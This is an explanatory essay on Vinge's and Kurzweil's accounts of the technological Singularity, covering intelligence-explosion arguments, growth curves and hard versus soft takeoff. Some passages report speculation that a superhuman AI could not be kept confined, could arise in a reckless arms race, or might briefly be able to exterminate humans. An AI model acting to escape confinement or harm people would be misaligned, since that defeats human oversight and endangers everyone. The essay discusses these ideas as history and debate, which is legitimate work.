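# The technological Singularity according to Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, and whether it would be sudden or gradual

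## Where the idea came from and what "sudden" and "gradual" can mean

The technological Singularity is a predicted transformation of human affairs by intelligence greater than human, whether in machines or in people joined to machines. Two writers did the most to spread the idea. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, described it as a break in history beyond which human models of the future fail. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, described it as part of a smooth, accelerating curve and put its date at 2045. People still disagree about whether the change would be sudden or gradual, partly because "sudden" can mean at least four different things.

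The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics it means a point where a function stops being well behaved. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0, where its size grows without limit. The function |x|, the distance of x from zero, has a milder one at the same point, where its graph turns a sharp corner and has no slope, though nothing becomes infinite. Vinge (2005), explaining his choice of word in slides for a talk, wanted only the mild sense, a place where some regularity is lost. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. The usual example is a black hole. Strictly, the singularity is at its centre, where the equations of general relativity break down, and the event horizon is the boundary that no light can leave. Writers on technology tend to conflate the two, and mostly mean the horizon,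 which an outside observer cannot see past.

Accounts of the technological use of "singularity" usually start with Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of Ulam's friend, one of the leading mathematicians of the century. In one sentence of this long memoir, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He does not say which of them used the phrase, and the passage does not mention superhuman machines. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge himself saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the Singularity.

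The idea predates the 1950s. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 worked out a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the machines. He had a forerunner in Alan Turing, who said in 1951, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes, that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip our "feeble powers". Turing did not, in that passage, give a mechanism for a runaway. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, did: once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and at that point an "explosion" will occur. The version that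 everyone cites is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out its logic in *The Singularity* (2010), and with his additions it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
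3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any that people can design. If people designed the first one, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, and to the third. If each does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, which Good called an "intelligence explosion".

Each step is open to dispute. The argument works only if intelligence is comparable between systems, and Chalmers grants that a critic might deny this. It also moves from what a machine could do to what it will do. Chalmers addresses that gap with a clause about "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others: a disaster, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention.

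For the question of speed, the more important gap is in step 4. Every machine can be better than its maker without the sequence getting far. If the first machine has an ability of 1, the second 1½, the third 1¾ and the fourth 1⅞, and the pattern continues, no machine ever reaches 2. The four steps also don't specify how long one machine needs to produce the next. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote a long study of the returns from reinvesting intelligence in better minds, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and headed its last chapter "An Open Problem". Chalmers restates Good's conclusion with deliberately loose timing. He reckons that human-level AI will come within centuries, AI smarter than any human within decades of that, and superintelligence within further decades. He thinks the last steps could well be much quicker, but someone could accept every premise in his version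 and still expect a transition longer than a human career.

Many people's idea of an "intelligence explosion" owes as much to a second mechanism, which Chalmers calls the "speed explosion". Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Either explosion could happen without the other, since a mind that runs twice as fast need not be any cleverer, but the two together would be formidable.

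### Two kinds of growth

The arithmetic of the speed explosion differs in kind from ordinary compound growth, and much of the later argument turns on the difference. Write A for the level of some ability, t for time and k for a constant. Growth is exponential when the rate of change is proportional to the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

Here A₀ is the starting level. The doubling time is always the same, about 0.69/k, and A is finite at every date however far ahead. Growth is hyperbolic when the rate of change is proportional to some power of the level greater than one, for instance its square:

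dA/dt = kA², which gives A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t)

Now each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4. In the formula, this endpoint is t = 1/(kA₀), where the denominator is zero and the formula gives infinity.

| Years elapsed | Every doubling takes two years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
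|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |

Someone who measured only at the start and end of the first two years could not tell the columns apart. A less obvious difference is that a hyperbola goes to infinity at a specific date, while an exponential curve has no special point. The bend where an exponential seems to take off moves whenever someone rescales the axes. So anyone who uses an exponential to date a Singularity has to choose a threshold on other grounds and find when the curve crosses it.

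*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave an early mathematical model of the idea. Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the pace of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, including artificial ones. If people spent enough each year to add, at the starting price, artificial capacity equal to a tenth of that of the human computer scientists, his equations went to infinity in about 11 years. With ten times the spending, they did so in 4.6 years. He did not believe in the infinity, because he thought that infinities in science usually mean the equations are failing. He settled on hundredfold growth over the 11 years instead.

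Forty years later, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) takes the same view in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and treats the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that date. A hyperbola might still describe much of the growth better than an exponential does. Ord also points out that there are other options. If dA/dt = A log A, growth outruns every exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind and thought a literal mathematical singularity unlikely.

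A hyperbola can fit past data well and then fail. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 24 estimates of world population across nearly two thousand years, and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed. They meant the curve seriously, but the exact day was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had an error bound of five and a half years either way. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and by the formula it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula matched the real numbers until the 1990s. The error bound runs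 to 2032, but it cannot explain why the curve diverged from the data three decades ago. Nearly two thousand years of good fit was weak evidence about the next seventy years, which is a reason for caution when extending a much shorter trend in computing.

### Four questions inside the word "sudden"

"Sudden" and "gradual" most obviously describe how long the change lasts. Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In his 2005 talk, Vinge called a takeoff soft if it takes years, perhaps with people still arguing about when it began and ended, and hard if it is over very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours. Others also call a takeoff hard if it takes months. Vinge's hard takeoff also arrives without obvious precursors, but how much warning people get is a separate question from how long the change lasts.

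How fast the change happens is separate from whether it skips intermediate levels. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, distinguishes "fast versus slow" from "continuous versus discontinuous". On the hyperbola in the table, the tenth doubling takes about 34 hours. Ability rises from 512 to 1,024 times its starting level and passes through every value in between, so the change is continuous, but anyone living through it would call it sudden. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts a change of roughly this shape and calls it "slow takeoff", a name that has long confused newcomers. A change can also be slow and discontinuous. If engineers produced one new machine every ten years, each a hundred times as capable as the last, the change would skip nearly every intermediate level and still take decades.

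Strict continuity is an idealisation. As Ord notes, each round of AI helping to build better AI takes time, potentially months or years, and capability rises in steps. The practical questions are how big the steps are and whether people can learn anything from one before the next arrives.

Whether a change is sudden or gradual also depends on whether everything changes together. If machines took over fifty occupations one after another, each within a single year, every worker affected would experience an abrupt loss, while a statistician would see a gradual change across the economy over fifty years. Both could be right about whether automation was "sudden" because one would be describing a job and the other the whole economy.

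Finally, people may or may not see the change coming. A total eclipse of the sun arrives in minutes, but astronomers know the date centuries ahead. The slowdown in population growth that made von Foerster's formula wrong took decades, yet it could not have been predicted from the formula. People might also know roughly when something will happen but have no idea what will follow. Similarly, Vinge gave a range of dates for greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030, but held that what came after was intrinsically harder to predict.

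The four questions have two possible answers each, which makes sixteen combinations, all logically possible. In practice the answers are slightly related. A takeoff of 100 hours leaves no time for a slow spread from one occupation to the next, and a long one gives people more chances to notice. But using a single word, "sudden" or "gradual", makes it seem that evidence on one question settles much more about the others than it does. For example, a smooth trend in some measure of AI ability is evidence against skipped levels, but doesn't by itself show how steep the trend will get.

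### Three schools

Like "sudden", the word "singularity" has several meanings. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping accounts of it. Yudkowsky's (2007) division into three schools is still the most useful. He put Kurzweil under "accelerating change", Vinge under the "event horizon", and Good and himself under the "intelligence explosion".

Each school has a modest claim and a strong one. The accelerating change school's modest claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, that let us forecast fairly precisely when particular technologies will arrive. The event horizon school's modest claim is that minds better than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything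 about that future, because predicting what a smarter mind would do takes a mind at least as smart. The intelligence explosion school starts from Good's loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that intelligence rises rapidly to superintelligence, though not necessarily along a smooth exponential.

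Yudkowsky argued that the three modest claims support one another, while the three strong ones tend to conflict. For example, a forecast that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts the strong event horizon claim that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim that progress should stop following the old curve once the minds doing the research run at the speed of transistors. In terms of the four questions, the strong form of accelerating change concerns continuity and foresight, the event horizon concerns only foresight, and the explosion mostly concerns duration. Yudkowsky took the event horizon to be the original meaning of "Singularity" because it was Vinge's.

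## Vinge's account: a break that human models cannot see past

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled thinking that if anyone ever built a machine of human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different, and in some sense unknowable, because people would no longer supply the creative impetus. He turned this idea into a 900-word piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

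In *Omni*, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought the prospect already troubled science fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead in a world readers could still understand, they had to put a nuclear war in between. Ten years later, for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he developed this novelist's complaint into an argument.

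### The argument of 1993

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and cleverer than people. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single mind. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident that such intelligence would arrive, since only one has to work.

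Vinge based his date mostly on hardware. Computers had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades, and the first three routes depend on them. In notes added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, Vinge (2013) says that the biological route does too, indirectly. From the hardware trend, he concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would come within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

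A hardware trend is a shaky way to get a date, because it shows when computers will match the brain's raw power only if that power is known, and in 1993 it wasn't. Vinge writes that at a workshop the previous year, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of a human brain, while others suspected the gap was a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, the smaller gap closes in 20 years and the larger one in about 66. Most participants thought parity was ten to forty years away. Vinge also expected the software to take many false starts and so to arrive some time after the hardware.

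He never changed the window, though, and in 2003 he still thought it reasonable. By then friends were asking him whether the Singularity was on schedule, and Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that it was. He died in 2024, and the window has four years left.

Vinge then argues, by analogy with evolution, that progress will speed up once a superhuman intelligence drives it. A species mostly adapts no faster than natural selection can work, because a new trait is tested by whether the animals that have it live or die. The world, he wrote, "acts as its own simulator". People can try things out in their heads first, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines could run such simulations much faster still, and he saw no reason why they would not use that speed to create still more intelligent machines, as in Good's argument, on an even shorter time scale.

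From this he concluded that the old rules would stop applying, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century. The trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were just tweaking some parameters. He could describe the world a month or two later, or a day or two later, only by comparing the change to the rise of humankind among the animals.

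Vinge also thought nobody could stop the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that banned the research would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also did not expect people to be able to keep a superhuman mind safely confined.

### Why a faster mind is not enough

Vinge thought the Singularity required superhuman minds, not just rapid progress. Without such minds, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In 1998 he agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, would not produce a singularity by itself. People would have astonishing tools, he thought, but the design problems would become too complex for them and overall progress would level off.

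Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running faster, such as a scanned human brain on a fast computer. At a million times human speed, such a mind would live through a thousand years in under nine hours, though Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, though he admitted that it was hard to say what one would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

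The dog example also raises a problem for Vinge. If speed alone can't raise a dog's mind to human level, it is not obvious why it would make a human-level AI strongly superhuman. Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion, raised this objection. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but saw no reason to expect an easy or immediate jump beyond it. Vinge observed that most people found human-level AI harder to believe in than the jump, but this doesn't answer More. There is a better answer in a parenthesis of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where Vinge allows that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. Dogs can't study and rewire dog minds, but AI researchers, human or artificial, can at least work on the design of an AI, so speed could help them produce a better mind. How much it would help is an empirical question, and Vinge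 had no estimate.

### Can anything be known about the other side?

Vinge sometimes stated the event horizon claim in its strongest form. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he said the word "singularity" was apt because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to critique this and Vinge's other claims for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and everyone then debated for two weeks in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, which was for enthusiasts of radical technology.

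People often defend unknowability by saying that superhuman minds will be to us as we are to insects. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer, accepted the comparison but concluded from it that people might correctly predict a few simple things about superhuman minds, while missing nearly everything that went on in them. Insects understand nothing, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works fairly well for dealing with people. Butterflies keep away from large animals, which helps them escape people trying to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived among humans.

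Finney's argument is enough to refute the claim that a superior mind would be "completely unknowable", but useful rules about such a mind may well exist without our being able to identify them in time. The insects got their rules from natural selection, which killed those with worse rules over a great many generations. People would have to find theirs by reasoning, before the Singularity.

Hanson objects that a goldfish fails to understand us because it cannot think abstractly at all, while people can. He thinks a creature with human-level cognition can understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, pointed to limits that would bind any mind, such as the rule that no signal travels faster than light. Bostrom noted that if we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to bring it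 about in one way rather than another, because we could not tell which actions would make things better. That is awkward for Vinge, who spent much of his time on that question.

Vinge accepted Nielsen's examples and said that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He stated his claim in a milder form, that superhuman intelligence would yield kinds of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than past advances. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman being might be no deeper than a person, but would have extraordinarily good intuition because it drew on a vast amount of unconscious processing. He thought that people could imagine such a being fairly well, since most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious too.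 He also wanted people to keep speculating, because in a slow transition, he wrote, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death.

Another contributor to the list, Michael Lorrey, suggested that "horizon" was a better word than "singularity", because a horizon recedes as you walk towards it and people whose intelligence was growing would see further as they went. Vinge accepted that someone who became superhuman would see it that way and might accept the change calmly. He kept his own word because he expected a change as large as the one from a chimpanzee to a human, and he doubted that someone who went through it would still be the same person. A child develops continuously from an embryo of four cells, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely seen further and further. The same transition could therefore feel gradual to people whose minds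 were growing with it but look like a complete break to everyone else.

In later talks Vinge returned to the stronger language. In 2007 he said that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, and in 2010 he asked whether anyone had learned more about the world after it and answered "no". He could defend only the milder claim that forecasts get much worse at a particular point, which is far weaker than saying that nobody can see past it.

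Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, thought the real disagreement was about time. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become incomprehensible to us over a billion years. In his view, Vinge was predicting this within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and had supported the prediction with little more than the analogy from evolution. Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while human brains ran at the same speed, and that the rate of progress hardly changed over the following century, even though computers became enormously faster.

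Finney had a good reply to the point about computers. In 1998 they still did a tiny share of the world's thinking, so even a large percentage increase in their power had little effect on the total. If the trend continued, their combined power would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades, and problem-solving ability might then grow with it. Hanson answered that growth at the pace of computer hardware would still mean a doubling about every two years, which is extremely fast for an economy but much slower than a transformation in days. Vinge's claim that progress would speed up remained plausible after the exchange, but there was little support for his claim that the change would come in the "blink of an eye".

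### Hard and soft takeoff

Vinge was less committed to a near-instant Singularity than Hanson's criticism suggests. He told the list that, for planning purposes, he divided the future into three cases: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no Singularity. Although he called it foolish to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely, starting in what he called fine-grained distributed systems, huge numbers of small networked processors in everyday objects. He ranked no Singularity second, because programmers would fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification (IA), through closer links between people and computers, tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as one large organism.

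Metaman would be a very gentle takeoff. Vinge recalled someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference saying that it had happened centuries ago. On the list, Damien Sullivan, one of the thirteen commentators, seriously argued something similar. Companies already make things that no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747, so perhaps the Singularity began with writing, money and law. Vinge could not firmly rule this out, and in his September 2005 talk he called humanity as a whole "a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If groups of people count as superhuman minds, it is very hard to say when a takeoff began.

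Vinge's definitions of hard and soft takeoffs also shifted. In the 2003 notes, a hard takeoff lasts a few hundred hours and a soft one lasts decades, perhaps more than a century. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, says a hard takeoff lasts a few days or hours and a soft one lasts years. The figure of 100 hours comes from Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. A five-year takeoff would have fallen between the two categories in 2003 but counted as soft in 2005. People who use the terms without giving a duration can easily mean different things by them.

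His belief in a hard takeoff was steadier. In 2005 he called it plausible, even likely. He gave his reasons most plainly in *Signs of the Singularity*, a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*. In the hard takeoff he described, one of the researchers' experiments finally succeeds and the result transforms the world within hours. As evidence that this could happen, he cited the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and, again, the rise of humans among the animals. Slammer is weak evidence because it shows only how quickly a finished program can copy itself to connected machines, not how quickly a program can become more intelligent. The rise of humans is also weak evidence because, though fast by the standards of evolution, it took many thousands of years. In 2010 he added the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years.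 He thought the coming era could see as much variety and change in decades, which by his own definitions would be a soft takeoff.

Vinge expected a hard takeoff but did not want one. His September 2005 talk includes the heading "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing". He compared the onset to an earthquake or an avalanche, and thought it quite possibly beyond any rational planning. It might come as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or at the chaotic end of an arms race. In 1998 he had described such a race between two states, each believing that the first to build a superhuman mind wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the contest narrows to a few final hours in which both take very large risks. He called that a possible "real extinction event". He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff, and named Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as an example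 of such a takeoff.

IA was his main suggestion for getting the soft kind. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many of whom had never thought about the Singularity. It might let people keep up as events approached the runaway. He conceded that this might not slow anything down, but it could allow some thoughtful control. Together with the internet, it could also let very large numbers of people watch and advise.

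Vinge's friend Mike Gannis thought this was backwards. He argued that humans still carry the effects of millions of years of violent evolution, and that a machine built from scratch might be much less destructive than a person with godlike powers. Vinge accepted the objection. In 1993 he had already worried that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He proposed encouraging public research, so that the work didn't all happen in secret military projects, and spreading the benefits as widely as possible.

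By 2010, Vinge also saw that the human half of the partnership does not improve. Networks link a few billion people at most, with brains of a fixed size, while the machines have far more room to grow. In 1993 he had proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to see whether they could beat either alone. For some years they could, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. If other kinds of work go the same way, IA would keep people involved for only part of a takeoff, and their involvement might end at the stage when Vinge most wanted it.

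### How it might fail, and the signs to watch for

In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) begins by saying that he still regards the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He then imagines elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the Singularity is.

Vinge thought that software failure would be the most plausible reason for the Singularity not to happen. Programmers would try to use ever more powerful computers, and their projects would fail on an ever larger scale. Customers would see no point in buying faster machines that nobody could use properly, so manufacturers would stop hurrying to build them. Moore's law would then fail, even without a physical barrier in sight. Research in materials science would stagnate, partly because it depended on new generations of computers, and the technologies that needed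 AI would never arrive. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

He sketched three futures that might follow. In the first, nations return to nuclear confrontation and end civilisation in an afternoon. In the second, a golden age, a smaller and well-educated population lives in peace for thousands of years. In the third, which he called the Wheel of Time, disasters and recoveries repeat endlessly. He thought this much more plausible than the golden age. Even that evening, he was still thinking about sudden change. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007) records that Vinge expected AIs to be wise enough to keep humans around as a backup. He answered "About four hours" when his host asked how long they might be clever enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to refrain.

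The software failure has a semi-serious law behind it, which he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. The effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

E = c log H

Here c is a constant. If H doubles every two years, log H rises by the same amount every two years, so E grows linearly while the hardware grows exponentially. Vinge admitted that the law as he had stated it was "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure effectiveness, an important omission. The playing strength of chess programs follows roughly this pattern, with each doubling of computer speed adding a similar number of rating points, and the programs still overtook the world champion. Linear growth is slower than exponential growth, but it passes any fixed level, including the human one, if the doublings continue for long enough.

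Vinge wanted scenarios to come with symptoms, so that people could tell which one they were in. In 1993 he said that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a smaller and smaller elite, until true technological unemployment arrived. In 1998 he added that the unemployment had to be persistent, and that jobs moving to new sectors would not count. The automation is visible in 2026. AI systems now write software and prove new theorems, whereas his own examples were programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design, which took over the drudgery. Lasting unemployment across the whole economy, the part of the symptom that would affect most people, has not appeared.

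He also expected ideas to spread ever faster. When he began writing, a new idea seemed to take decades to reach the general culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Nobody has an agreed way to measure this, so it is a poor test. The best evidence for it may be the spread of the Singularity idea itself. He predicted that the idea would become commonplace, and superhuman AI, which worried novelists in 1983, is now the declared aim of several large companies.

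In 1993 Vinge said that if the Singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work for the next generation of machines. The clock speed of ordinary processors did stop rising in about 2005, but the cause was heat, and manufacturers got round it by running many processors in parallel, which suits neural networks very well. So clock speed alone was a misleading test of his prediction. The chain of events he described in 2007 has not started either. It begins with falling demand for powerful computers, and AI developers in 2026 want more of them than manufacturers can supply.

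Vinge proposed his best test in 1998. If programmers went on engineering their systems step by step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for their largest systems, the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. In an April 2005 talk, he listed evolution and teaching among the coming approaches to programming. He expected such software to waste far more computing power than the worst programmers of 2005 did, and nobody would be able to say exactly where the waste was. Neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of writing line by line, took over image recognition in 2012, within his ten to fifteen years, and every leading AI system now works this way.

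This was an impressive forecast, and it is evidence against the failure he feared most, but it is much weaker evidence about speed. A list of symptoms fits poorly with a hard takeoff, which by his definition has no obvious precursors. Thirty years of visible symptoms look more like the approach to a soft takeoff, unless the last stretch is much faster than everything before it.

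## Kurzweil's account: accelerating returns and the date 2045

Kurzweil agrees with Vinge that intelligence greater than human will transform human life, but his account starts much earlier. In Vinge's argument, progress speeds up once a superhuman mind takes over the research. Kurzweil thinks that a single process has been speeding up since the first cells, and that the Singularity is the period when it becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He extrapolates from this acceleration to a specific year, whereas Vinge gave only a range.

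### How returns accelerate

Kurzweil calls this process the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) bases it on two feedback loops. In the first, an evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to create the next. DNA recorded which designs had worked, so later experiments could build on them. Much later, humans used abstract thought and opposable thumbs to make tools, and then used those tools to make better ones. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution through the same loop. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gives the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers that worked out many details of the next generation's design.

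The second loop is economic. As a technology gets cheaper, people find more uses for it and spend more on improving it. Computing in the 1940s consisted of a handful of projects, and by 2005 the industry had revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year. Kurzweil concludes that the growth rate of computing itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

No single technology can improve exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as engineers exhaust what the method can do. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argues that the overall trend continues because a new technology takes over. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Transistors, which were already used in portable radios, then replaced tubes in computers. Each new S-curve is typically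 steeper and taller than the last, so a series of them can add up to exponential growth. Kurzweil also says that even an invention as important as DNA or the computer brings a surge of improvement, not an instantaneous jump, so in his account progress is continuous and does not skip levels.

An S-curve does not guarantee that a new technology will replace the old one, though. Kurzweil's evidence is that computing had already passed through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators through relays, tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. He expected a sixth, three-dimensional molecular computing, to take over before 2020, perhaps with circuits made of carbon nanotubes, but it did not. Much of the improvement came instead from parallel silicon chips that suit neural networks. Kurzweil had partly anticipated this, since his projections assumed that neural-network calculations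 would be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones.

His 2001 essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount that people spend on computing. With a and b as constants, he assumes:

V = aW and dW/dt = bNV

If spending stays constant, W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate of W does too, and the solution is an exponential of an exponential, which stays finite at every date. Kurzweil makes an algebraic error here, and his general solution has only t² in the exponent, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.

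The model's result depends mostly on the second equation, which assumes that twice as much computing produces new knowledge twice as fast, however much people already know. The model has no term for improvements becoming harder to find, which would slow growth.

### A century of cheaper computing

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. For each, he plots how many calculations per second $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation. On his logarithmic scale, ordinary exponential growth would make a straight line, but his points curve upwards. He says the number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000.

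The improvement is real and enormous, but it is less clear whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. The economist William Nordhaus, in *The Progress of Computing*, found perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the Second World War, then a sharp acceleration, then growth averaging close to 50% a year from 1940 to 2002. This looks more like a single acceleration than a continuous one. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* supports Kurzweil's view with long data series running from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits and from punch cards to optical disks. The two findings can be reconciled, because one big acceleration in the 1940s would bend a century-long curve upwards even if growth had been steady ever since.

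Recent data favour steady growth. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, almost exactly Nordhaus's rate, which means it doubled every 1.7 years (with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3). The curve Kurzweil fitted in 2001 implies a doubling time of less than eleven months by 2026.

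The same figures offer a rough test of his second loop. Quarterly spending on AI chips, which should drive the loop, rose from about $4 billion to $60 billion over this period, but the long-run rate of improvement barely changed. The test is rough because research takes years to reach a product, and because strong demand lets Nvidia, the dominant supplier, charge high margins that hide some of the technical progress. Growth was also uneven, almost flat until mid-2024 and then close to a doubling every year as a new generation of chips took over.

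*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* defends Kurzweil's chart by adding a 2023 graphics card to it and finding the trend essentially unbroken. But one well-chosen product is weak evidence about the average, and on a chart that covers more than a century, a change in the growth rate over one decade is hard to see. Over ten years, the difference between doubling every year and doubling every 1.7 years is a factor of about 17, which is little more than one gridline on a scale where each gridline marks a factor of ten.

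### Milestones from cells to the web

To link computing to biological evolution, Kurzweil plots major transitions in the history of life and technology. One axis shows how long ago each transition happened and the other shows how long the next one took to follow, both on logarithmic scales. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, and the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. The points between these two fall close to a straight line.

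Kurzweil answers the obvious objection that he chose the points himself by combining fifteen lists of key events, from sources that include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined lists show the same trend. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, had grouped the events from such lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which also follow the trend.

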